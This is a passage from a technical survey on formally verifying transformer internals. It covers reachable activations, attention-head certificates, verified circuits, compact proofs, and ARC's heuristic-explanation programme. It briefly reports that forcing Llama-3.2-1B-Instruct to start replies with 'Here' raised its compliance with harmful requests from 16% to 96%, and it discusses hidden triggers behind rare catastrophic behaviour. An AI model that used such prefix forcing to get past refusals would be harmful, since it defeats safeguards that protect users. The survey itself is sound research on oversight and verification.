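These results concern only exact matches. The theorem for random vectors applies even to a vector of length one billionth, so it does not show that steered states are far from reachable ones. In Khatri's measurements, changing only the batch size typically moved a hidden state by around 1% in bfloat16, so exact equality has little practical meaning. If a condition such as $w \cdot h + b < 0$ fails clearly at one point, it also fails at nearby points. To dismiss a violation, a user therefore has to show that no reachable activation lies close to it. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

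Text may also produce the same behaviour as steering even when it cannot produce the same hidden state. Forcing Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to begin its responses with "Here" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 16% to 96%, compared with 98% under steering.

### Can the reachable activations be enclosed?

If the input may be any sequence of embedding vectors, no useful enclosure exists. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that such inputs can produce every possible hidden state in a standard transformer. Each step adds an output $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ to the stream $x$, and layer normalisation keeps this output bounded. To reach a target $y$, one needs an $x$ with

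$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The right-hand side maps a sufficiently large ball into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. On GPT-2, a gradient search found suitable inputs for all 45 sentences tested, including 25 made of random tokens. An enclosure must therefore restrict the embeddings, for example by using the fact that real prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

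The same boundedness provides a crude enclosure for real prompts. Jiang and Haghtalab show that all the blocks together can move the stream at any position by at most a constant $C$, whatever the text and its length:

$$\|h_i^{L} - h_i^{0}\| \le C$$

GPT-2 small has $50{,}257 \times 1{,}024$, or about 51 million, possible starting vectors $h_i^0$, and every reachable activation lies within $C$ of one of them. Jiang and Haghtalab do not calculate $C$ for any model. It would probably be too large to be useful, because it is the sum of separate worst cases for every block.

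A much tighter enclosure is possible for the first attention step. Each head there reads only normalised starting vectors and outputs a weighted average of their values. Its contribution along a probe direction therefore lies between the smallest and largest of 51 million numbers, one for each possible starting vector, which a computer can easily calculate. This range holds for every prompt. From the second block on, the possible vectors can't be listed this way, because each one depends on all the text before it.

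*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) gives a bound for a single attention layer when part of the text is fixed and an attacker chooses $k$ further tokens. It identifies outputs that the attacker cannot produce, but the bound loosens in proportion to $k$ and contains a factor $e^\alpha$ with

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\, \sigma_k\, M_u\, M_x}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

$\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_k$ are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, and $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the greatest lengths of the chosen and the fixed token vectors. If the matrices don't stretch vectors and the vectors have length 27.7, as normalised vectors in GPT-2 small do before the learned gain, $\alpha$ is 96 and the factor in the bound is about $10^{42}$. The bound then excludes almost nothing unless the attention scores among the fixed tokens are similarly extreme. Searches suggest that a great deal is reachable.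 For passages from Wikipedia, adding at most ten tokens in front was enough to make the true next token the model's top choice in 97% of cases.

A learned description of the reachable activations can fit them more closely, but the fit isn't guaranteed. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, on a billion hidden states from the middle layers of two Llama models. When they added noise to real hidden states in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reconstructed them with the diffusion model, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for decomposing hidden states.

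The training data came from ordinary web pages, so the model may be least accurate for the unusual prompts that attackers write. Using it to define a region would also require a verifier to process an additional 3.4-billion-parameter network. The model could still help sort violations. Luo and colleagues use it to move steered hidden states back towards natural ones, and a user could do the same with a violation and check whether the property still fails. If it does, the violation is a better starting point for finding an actual prompt.

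## Certificates obtained so far for attention heads and circuits

A verifier can start at the embeddings and carry bounds forward to a single attention head, instead of drawing a region around recorded activations. Zhang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 with their three conditions on attention weights: the position with the most weight stays the same, chosen "evidence" positions receive at least a minimum share of the weight, and entropy stays within a set range. Their main input set is the embedding ball, so most of the certificates concern how stable a head's attention is around a single prompt.

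### Keeping the products of noise terms

The zonotopes used by Bonaert and colleagues cannot represent products of two noise terms exactly, so each product must be bounded using new, independent noise terms. Zhang and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which keep these products. Without layer normalisation, queries and keys are linear in the embeddings, so the difference between two attention scores is exactly a quadratic polynomial in the noise terms.

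The position with the highest score also receives the most weight, so a verifier can check the top target without bounding the softmax. Suppose that the score for "in" minus the score for "Paris" is

$$-1 + 0.3\,\varepsilon_1 - 0.2\,\varepsilon_2 + 0.4\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 - 0.5\,\varepsilon_1^2$$

where both noise terms lie between −1 and 1. The two linear terms add at most 0.3 and 0.2, and the product adds at most 0.4. The last term adds nothing, because a square is never negative. The total is at most −0.1, so "Paris" stays on top. A method that treated $\varepsilon_1^2$ as an arbitrary number between −1 and 1 would get an upper bound of 0.4 and prove nothing.

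For evidence and entropy, the method also uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The lower ends sum to one, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest. If each weight could vary independently, the first and second could tie at 0.5. A constrained polynomial zonotope stores such conditions alongside the polynomial.

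GPT-2 normalises its vectors before attention, which adds a part that is not polynomial. The method encloses this part with extra independent noise terms.

### Two heads with the same label

Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier labelled two heads in GPT-2 small's first block, 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate-token heads. When a name appears a second time in a sentence, such a head attends to the first occurrence. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to certify which token each head attends to most from the second occurrence.

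| Head | Expected target on the unchanged prompt | Certified at radius 0.0005 | At 0.001 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Running the model on the 60 sentences already separates the two heads, 36 to 60, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in describing the difference of 98 percentage points as invisible to the inspection of single inputs. The certificates also show that head 0.1's attention is close to a tie on almost every sentence, or at least that the method cannot rule this out. The study gives no attack results for these two heads on these sentences, but for first-block heads in general the certified rate was close to the share that survived attack, so most of the difference is probably real.

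A high certified rate does not mean that a head matters for the task either. Heads 0.3 and 0.4, which are not part of the published pair, jointly kept their top targets on all 60 sentences at a radius of 0.001. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1,218 parameters and two heads to find a marked token, then removed one head. Over 20 training runs, the remaining model was right on 84.5% of attacked inputs when they removed the head with the more stable attention, compared with 78.5% when they removed the head with the smaller gradient. The task requires attention that shifts with the input, so the stable head contributed little. Low stability thus counted against head 0.1 in one experiment and in favour of a head in the other, because the certificate establishes how far attention can move but not whether it should.

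The most informative certificates in the study extend beyond the usual ball to sets that contain five paraphrases and the mixtures between them. In BERT-tiny's first block, both heads passed all three tests almost everywhere within the ball. Over the paraphrase sets, the certified top-target rate ranged from 43 to 57% for one head and from 0 to 57% for the other, depending on the set.

### Deeper blocks and larger models

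The table compares certified rates for the top target with the share of cases in which random sampling and gradient attacks found no violation. No sound method can certify more than that share, because it cannot certify a case with a known violation. All prompts had eight tokens.

| Model and block | Radius | Prompts | Certified | Survived attack | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 5 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% |
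| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 5 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 1 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 3 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.001 | 3 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 1.0% |

By the third block, the method does only slightly better than plain intervals. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, about three times as many as GPT-2 small, and each prompt took about 45 minutes. CROWN did worse than intervals in all of these cases, certifying 0.2% in the second block of GPT-2 small. The version tested had no slope optimisation, and it bounded each of the 64 products in an attention score separately, so it missed cancellations between them.

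To reach the second block, the method replaces everything below it with a linear approximation around the prompt $x_0$:

$$f(x_0 + \delta) \approx f(x_0) + J\delta$$

The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the hidden states with respect to the embeddings. For eight tokens in GPT-2 small, it has 6,144 columns. The method keeps the 128 largest and moves the rest into an error term. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the second block to this truncation. An approach that passed polynomial zonotopes through the model layer by layer certified nothing in that block, so the deeper results depend on the linear shortcut.

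The same shortcut works for the whole model. For 50 prompts, Zhang and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 small's most probable next token stays the same throughout the ball when the perturbation passes through all twelve blocks. They report certificates for 98% of the prompts at a radius of 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. The attacks left the predicted token unchanged for 100%, 96% and 90% of the prompts at the same radii.

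### An error term estimated from thirty points

The linear approximation is not exact, so a proof has to bound its error. For each entry $i$ of the hidden state, the following inequality holds:

$$|f_i(x_0 + \delta) - f_i(x_0) - \nabla f_i(x_0) \cdot \delta| \;\le\; \epsilon \max_{z} \|\nabla f_i(z) - \nabla f_i(x_0)\|_1$$

Here $z$ ranges over the whole ball and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If the gradient barely changes within the ball, the function is nearly linear and the error is small. But nobody knows how to compute a tight value for this maximum in a transformer. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by calculating the gradient at 30 sampled points, taking the largest change, adding a correction and multiplying by a safety factor of 1.5. The true maximum may be larger than this estimate, since the space has 6,144 dimensions.

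For the next-token results, they also need to know how far the final hidden state can move. They estimate this from 20 sampled perturbations and double the result. (A proved limit on this movement would also limit how far any linear probe's score on that state can change.)

The paper calls all its certified results sound. By the definition of soundness that verifiers normally use, the results beyond the first block are not, because the error term is an estimate. Zhang and colleagues point out that a proved bound exists as a fallback:

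$$2 L \epsilon \sqrt{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of input values, and $L$ is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. On a four-layer model of width 8, this bound was 75 to 2,000 times as large as the sampled estimate. An error term is safe only if it is at least as large as the true error. The paper argues that the estimate preserves soundness because it always lies below the proved bound, but that doesn't show the estimate is large enough. If the true error is 0.05 and the proved bound is 1, an estimate of 0.01 lies below the bound but is too small. Using the proved bound as the error term would be sound, but it is so large that it would probably certify very little, and the paper gives no certified rates for it.

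Attacks broke two of the GPT-2 certificates when the next-token test used an earlier safety factor of 1.5. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2 and repeated the test, which lowered the certified rate at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. Attacks then broke no certificates in 450 combinations of prompt and radius on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. This is decent evidence that failures are rare, though Zhang and colleagues chose the new factor after seeing failures on the same GPT-2 prompts.

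First-block certificates don't need the sampled term, and the top-target results there look consistent, but the evidence results don't. At a radius of 0.005, the paper reports that 85.4% of 480 cases in GPT-2's first block are certified to keep enough weight on the evidence, but that only 44.8% survive attack. Taken at face value, attacks refute at least 195 certificates. The paper attributes the difference to attacks disrupting the evidence mass where the method certifies it, yet an appendix reports no unsound results. Perhaps the two percentages refer to slightly different conditions. Otherwise there is a mistake in the mathematics or the code, and until the cause is found, the evidence certificates shouldn't be relied on. One top-target result on the four-layer model has a smaller version of the same problem, with 85% certified and 80% surviving.

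### Circuits that provably match the whole network

A certificate for a head's attention doesn't show that the head, or a circuit containing it, accounts for the model's output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) examines whether circuits account for the outputs of image classifiers. Researchers normally test a circuit by overwriting the activations of all other components with fixed values, such as zeros or averages (called patching), and checking that the output stays about the same on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues want the output to stay the same on every input in a continuous set.

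Let $f$ be the full network and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ the output when the circuit $C$ runs on $x$ and all other components have the activations $\alpha$. A circuit is input-robust if, for a fixed $\alpha$ such as all zeros,

$$\forall z \in Z:\ \|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f(z)\| \le \delta$$

It is patching-robust if the input stays fixed and the remaining components may take any activations that they have on some input in $Z$:

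$$\forall z \in Z:\ \|f_C(x \mid \alpha(z)) - f(x)\| \le \delta$$

A simple example is a network that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ for inputs between −1 and 1, with a circuit that consists of the first neuron. Setting the second neuron to zero, or to its value on another input, changes the output by at most 0.1, so the circuit has both properties for $\delta = 0.1$.

Input robustness and patching robustness are both claims about two runs, which standard verifiers can't process directly. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both parts receive the same input, and the property limits the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the combined network has two inputs. The circuit runs on $x$, the full model runs on $z$, and the components missing from the circuit take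 their values from the full model's run. α,β-CROWN can then process the combined network like any other.

Their basic algorithm for finding a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove components one at a time. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the property still holds without it. For input robustness, the table compares the results with those of the same search using sampled inputs. Components are neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets. Each number is an average over 100 batches of images.

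| Dataset | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Sampled circuits that are robust | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The verified search returns only robust circuits, by design. The ordinary search often returns circuits that are not robust, even though each needs only a few more components to be. Results for patching were similar, and 33 to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were robust to other activations. These failures are a reason to doubt sampled tests of circuits, although networks trained on small images may not be representative of language models.

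Hadad and colleagues also ask when a circuit is as small as possible, and a toy example shows why this is hard to determine. Six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or, and the network combines them with $\oplus$ to get $x_2$. The first three components form a correct circuit because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a correct circuit with one component. A search that tries only single removals can therefore stop at three components.

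If adding components to a correct circuit always leaves it correct, the basic algorithm finds a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring input and patching robustness together ensures that additions preserve correctness, provided that the patching set includes the input set and that any mixture of activations from different inputs is itself reachable. The second condition is demanding because later activations in a real network depend on earlier ones. Even when both conditions hold, there may be a smaller circuit elsewhere in the network. To check, one can find sets of components whose joint removal always breaks the circuit. Every correct circuit must contain at least one member of each set, which gives a lower limit on its size. Some circuits in the experiments reached this limit and are therefore the smallest possible.

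None of the tested networks contains attention. Each query must also bound both the full model and the copy, so on a language model the method would have the same loose bounds and memory demands as any other verifier. But on networks it can handle, it gives the most direct guarantee of the three studies, because its proof relates the circuit to the unmodified network and uses no sampled quantities.

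### A circuit built to be verified

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani obtained a proof at the scale of GPT-2 small by changing the model until the proof became easy. The task is to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double, and only the scores of these two tokens count.

Somani took a model the size of GPT-2 small, in which he had already replaced softmax and GELU with piecewise-linear functions, and removed its layer normalisation. Over 5,000 further training steps, he gradually changed each of the 25 normalisation operations into multiplication by a fixed number, which the next linear layer can absorb. The loss on web text rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. A conventional model trained on the same data had a loss of 3.1340, so the changes together raised the loss by about 0.07. This is encouraging for verification in general, because the division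 in layer normalisation makes models hard to verify.

Searching the trained model for small, exact circuits was less successful. Somani tested each candidate on prompts not used to select it. For a related task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, the first circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts and the second on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so it explained almost nothing. A quotation circuit with 17 edges was wrong on one of 512 prompts. Both tasks require the model to copy the type of an opening mark, so they differ in how the model distributes the computation across its components.

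He therefore replaced two heads of the quotation circuit, 7.11 and 9.0, with program heads. An explicit rule about token identities and positions determines where a program head attends, so the head has no queries or keys to multiply, but it keeps its value and output matrices. On a small model with about 8,000 parameters, removing normalisation had cut the number of solver assertions per edge from 113,000 to 66,000, and program heads cut it to 31,000.

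After retraining around the programs, the large model answered correctly, but it also did so with both programs switched off. Somani found that the model had a second way to reach the answers from the beginning. In the version without normalisation, deleting both heads before he installed any program left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct. In the final version, he froze all parameters outside the program heads. Deleting those heads therefore leaves the same model as before the adjustment, so the adjustment cannot have created another way around them.

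The resulting circuit has three edges. Information flows from the embeddings to the first block's MLP, from there to program head 7.11, and from the head to the scores of the two quotation marks. Somani verified four properties of this circuit on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half of them with each kind of quotation mark:

- It chooses the right mark on every prompt.
- It gives the same answer to prompts that differ only in irrelevant content.
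- Deleting any one of the edges changes the answer on 640 prompts.
- The answer stays the same if every entry of the final stream vector changes by up to 0.01.

For the last property, let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong mark, and let $u$ and $u'$ be the rows of the output matrix for these two tokens. A change of up to $\epsilon$ in each entry can reduce $m$ by at most $\epsilon\|u - u'\|_1$, so the answer is safe exactly when

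$$m > \epsilon\,\|u - u'\|_1$$

The smallest safe radius across all prompts was 0.01515. Verification took 67 seconds in total, using exact rational arithmetic and no search. A general encoding, in which the solver computes the intermediate values, took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt.

The first three properties concern a finite list, so running the circuit on all the prompts would also establish them, apart from rounding. The fourth covers infinitely many vectors, but they lie after the last MLP, and only the final linear step follows. The proof never carries a range of inputs through an attention head or an MLP. It also concerns the circuit in isolation, with all other contributions set to zero. When Somani ran the complete rebuilt model on the same 1,280 prompts, it was right on all of them, but because of the second route it would be right on 1,256 of them without the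 program heads. Somani states these limits and records a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails.

### What each proof covers

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hadad and colleagues | *Towards Verifiable Transformers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | BERT-tiny, GPT-2 small and medium | Small image classifiers | GPT-2-sized model, rebuilt |
| What may vary | Embeddings near one prompt | Pixels near given images, or patched activations | Nothing beyond 1,280 prompts, apart from the final stream vector |
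| Claim | A head's attention, or the next token, is stable | The circuit's output is close to the model's | A three-edge circuit closes quotations correctly |
| Weakest point | Error term from samples beyond the first block | No attention layers | The original model computes the answer differently |

No study has proved a property through several blocks of an unmodified pretrained language model, without relying on sampled quantities, for an input set with many real prompts. The first-block results of Zhang and colleagues come closest in one respect, because paraphrase sets include several prompts, but each hidden state in that block depends on only one token and its position.

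### Programs and automata in place of the model

One could go further than rebuilding a single head to make a proof easy, and replace the entire model with code that existing tools can verify. Max Tegmark proposes this in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network would learn a task, and an automated system would then extract the learned algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code. In a small demonstration, Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers, automatically converted it into a Python program, and proved in Dafny, a language for verified software, that the program adds all numbers correctly.

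The proof applies only to the program, so the network might still make a mistake on some long number that nobody tried. Under Tegmark's proposal this would be harmless, because people would run the program and discard the network. That works for addition, which has a short exact algorithm. Tegmark suspects that most of a large language model's parameters store facts and that the algorithms are a small, separable part. If he is wrong, the extracted program may be as hard to analyse as the network.

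Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, work with C-RASP, a programming language designed to match what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program counts how often certain conditions have held so far and compares the counts. To recognise balanced brackets, for instance, it checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and use an existing model checker to prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, whatever their length. Using this check, they found smaller equivalent programs for 15 of 18 test languages within five minutes each.

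These proofs cover texts of unlimited length, which no method in this section does for trained transformers. But the programs came from a random search, not from transformers. The search used 1,000 labelled examples per language or, in the minimisation task, a given program. According to Jiang and colleagues, existing translations from transformers to such programs work only for idealised transformers. A verified C-RASP program can show that a transformer could solve a task correctly, but not that a particular trained transformer does.

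Agarwal and colleagues do start from a transformer, if only one with a single attention layer, and derive a weighted automaton. This is a machine with $r$ states and a matrix $M_t$ for each token $t$. Its output for a text is a product of these matrices between a start vector and an end vector:

$$A(t_1 \dots t_n) = \nu^\top M_{t_1} M_{t_2} \cdots M_{t_n}\, \tau$$

To find the matrices, one fills a large table with the transformer's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a maximum length $\theta$. If the table has rank $r$, an automaton with $r$ states reproduces the transformer exactly on texts up to that length. If the table is only close to rank $r$, the error grows in proportion to the distance. This provably links the automaton to the original model, but the table is prohibitively large. With GPT-2's vocabulary and beginnings and endings of at most two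 tokens, it would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer.

They also propose linking the automaton to the model with a statistical test that requires only samples of the model's text. The test accepts the automaton if its distribution over texts appears close enough to the model's. Even for texts of up to two tokens, the test would need on the order of 100 million samples. A total difference of $\varepsilon$ between the distributions still allows the probability of any event to differ by up to $\varepsilon/2$, so the model could have a rare harmful output that the automaton lacks. The automaton is matched only to the model's outputs, so its states need not correspond to the model's hidden states, and a proof about the automaton's states would not carry over to a probe.

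A stricter approach is to check the replacement against the model on every input in a bounded set. In a separate part of *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate a circuit for quotation marks and then wrote a program to explain it. The program agreed with all the examples used to select it, but a solver found that on the input `!"!` the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

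For continuous input sets, the paired encoding of Hadad and colleagues suggests how to make the link formal. Let $s_P$ be a score computed by the replacement and $s_M$ the same score computed by the original model. If

$$|s_P(x) - s_M(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad s_P(x) < -\delta \quad \text{for all } x \in X,$$

then $s_M(x) < 0$ on all of $X$. The second inequality may be easy to prove when the replacement is simple. The first requires bounds on the original model over the whole input set, and if those bounds are loose, $\delta$ becomes too large for the second inequality to hold. Replacing the model with a program therefore avoids the hard part of verification only for people who are willing to run the program instead.

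## Whether understanding a model can shorten the proof

One can also keep the model, rather than replace it with a program, and use an account of how it works to shorten the proof. For example, someone who knows that a function squares its input can prove in one line that the output is never negative, instead of having to check every input. An explanation of a network's mechanism might help in the same way, by identifying inputs that the verifier can treat as a single case.

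### A model that finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. (This is a different Gross from the one behind LLMChecker.) Each model has one attention head, hidden states of 32 numbers, and no MLP or layer normalisation. There are $64^4$ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough to run them all. The 151 trained models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

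The goal is to prove a lower limit $b$ on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs:

$$\Pr_x[F(x) \text{ is correct}] \ge b$$

This is weaker than a claim about every input, since $b = 0.95$ allows errors on up to 5% of them, but it covers the model's whole input space instead of a small ball around one prompt. The proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, written by hand, that a program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The second is a run of that program on one model's weights, which gives $b$. The run makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length in arithmetic operations.

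They first worked out how the models find the largest number. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copies what it attends to. If the input contains 50, 49, 30 and 10, about 77% of the weight goes to 50 and 23% to 49, so 50 gets the highest output score.

One of the proofs uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Suppose the largest number in an input is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are 30 and 10. If the model is right on all inputs that contain only 50, 20 and 30, and on all those that contain only 50, 20 and 10, it is also right on the input that contains both 30 and 10. The program therefore needs to consider only three different numbers at a time. It also computes the head's behaviour for each pair of numbers in advance, so each check takes little computation. A shorter proof considers only two numbers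 at a time.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with a correction for averages | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the correction | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The first step makes the proof 4 million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. The second makes it only 16 times shorter and loses 25 points. The second step would matter more for a larger vocabulary such as GPT-2's, whose 50,257 tokens form about $10^{14}$ triples but only 2.5 billion pairs.

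The bound drops because the shorter proof again adds up worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a model's margin is the sum of $f = -10y$ and $g = 10y + z$, where $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The sum is $z$, so its minimum is 0. Minimising the two parts separately gives −10 for $f$ (at $y = 1$) and 0 for $g$ (at $y = 0$), a total of −10. The correction moves the average of $g$ over $z$, which is $10y + 0.5$, from $g$ to $f$. The first part is then always 0.5 and the second is at least −0.5, so the bound is 0, the true minimum. This works well when $g$ depends strongly on one variable and weakly on the other. Gross and colleagues knew where to apply it because they had studied which quantities in the model barely change.

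Better explanations also tended to give better bounds at the same proof length. The short proofs describe the head's attention scores by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. The proved accuracy tended to be higher in models where this pattern accounted for more of the scores. Gross and colleagues could not much shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies, and they link this to their incomplete understanding of how it copies.

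### Errors that pile up without structure

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Approximating that product by its main pattern leaves only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately takes less work because the full product is never computed, but the proof must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy became trivial.

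For example, if two vectors each contain 32 random signs, their inner product is typically about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, but it can be as large as 32. A bound computed without information about how the signs line up must use 32. Over three multiplications, the overestimate could grow to a factor of about 180. At GPT-2 small's width of 768, the factor would be about 28 for a single multiplication. Multiplying the actual matrices would rule out the worst case, but the short proof was meant to avoid that computation.

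Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they don't build up. If so, a deeper understanding of the model would not remove them. The problem arises even in the study's one-layer models, and additional layers loosen the bounds further.

### Modular arithmetic and other follow-ups

Later work added MLPs. A standard test case in interpretability is a small transformer that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier studies had described the algorithm these models use but treated the MLP as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the MLP as a form of numerical integration, in which a sum over neurons approximates an integral, and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

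Other researchers applied the method to group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), these studies obtained useful bounds, and more detailed explanations gave better ones. Proofs therefore offer a way to compare explanations, which the field needs. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams whose explanations of the same model both looked valid but contradicted each other. They consider compact proofs promising, although Jaburi contributed a proof to the original study and so is not neutral.

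*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle for larger models. It proposes starting from a sparse crosscoder, a network trained to split the hidden states of several layers into one shared set of features. A program, rather than a person, could then find the features that a proof uses. But for an attention head in one of its examples, the paper leaves the formal proof and a fuller account of what the head copies to future work. Compact proofs therefore still cover only small models on exact mathematical tasks.

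### Why proof may be too strict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, funded the original study. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes from that study that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

ARC's main reason is that a proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. For example, an early neuron in an image model might detect curves and feed a later neuron. Proving that the later neuron responds to curves requires showing that no other neuron cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume that none does unless somebody finds one.

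ARC also argues that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect this because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common. A network's leftover errors may likewise cancel for no particular reason, and then there is no structure on which to base a short proof.

This argument is plausible, but it is not a theorem about neural networks. The example of π shows that some simple statements are hard to prove, but not that a given safety property is one of them. A property with a wide margin can also be proved with a loose bound. The strongest evidence for ARC's view is how quickly the proved accuracy fell in a model with a single attention head.

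### Heuristic explanations

ARC's alternative is to assume by default that there is no structure and to make the best estimate from whatever structure someone has pointed out. For π, this gives an estimate of one tenth. ARC calls such an argument a heuristic explanation. It measures the quality of an explanation in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains}$$

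The first term counts the choices in the explanation that could have been made differently, at one bit for each yes-or-no choice. The second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is, given the explanation. A good explanation has a low total, so adding detail is worthwhile only if it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. If an explanation predicts TRUE with probability $p$ for each combination, the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(1/p)$ bits.

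| What the explanation uses | Predicted chance of TRUE | Explanation (bits) | Remaining (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 78.125% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, which gives the 75%. Two halves of the circuit feed this last gate, and the NOT gates follow a regular pattern across 15 matching pairs of positions. Describing that pattern takes 15 bits and barely improves the total. The pattern becomes useful once one also notices that each of the seven AND or OR gates in the top half has the opposite gate in the bottom half. Together, these two patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. A small example is "(A and B) or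 (not A or not B)", which is true whatever A and B are.

The last explanation in the table amounts to a proof, but the two before it do not. Their estimates of 75% and 78% were both wrong, and each changed when somebody pointed out more structure. A heuristic explanation, unlike a proof, can be overturned in this way. If TRUE meant that a probe for harmful intent fires, each discovery would have raised the estimated risk, and nobody could have told from the earlier explanations that there was more to find.

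Heuristic estimates can be much more accurate than proved bounds. ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the model that finds the largest of four numbers. The explanation roughly follows the proof that considers three numbers at a time, but it estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its result is much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bound is.

### The programme in 2026

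ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete goal that ARC adopted that year. Given an explanation of a network, an algorithm should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation. The algorithm must derive its estimate from the network's structure. If it checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it may not assume that the other inputs also give 1 unless the explanation provides a reason.

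ARC is mainly interested in rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, so one would need around $10^{18}$ random inputs to see a single case. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million inputs. But the combined estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If one hidden trigger causes all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

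ARC also argues that the algorithm does not need to be able to check whether the explanation is true. ARC expects accuracy to come from the process that builds the explanation alongside the model during training.

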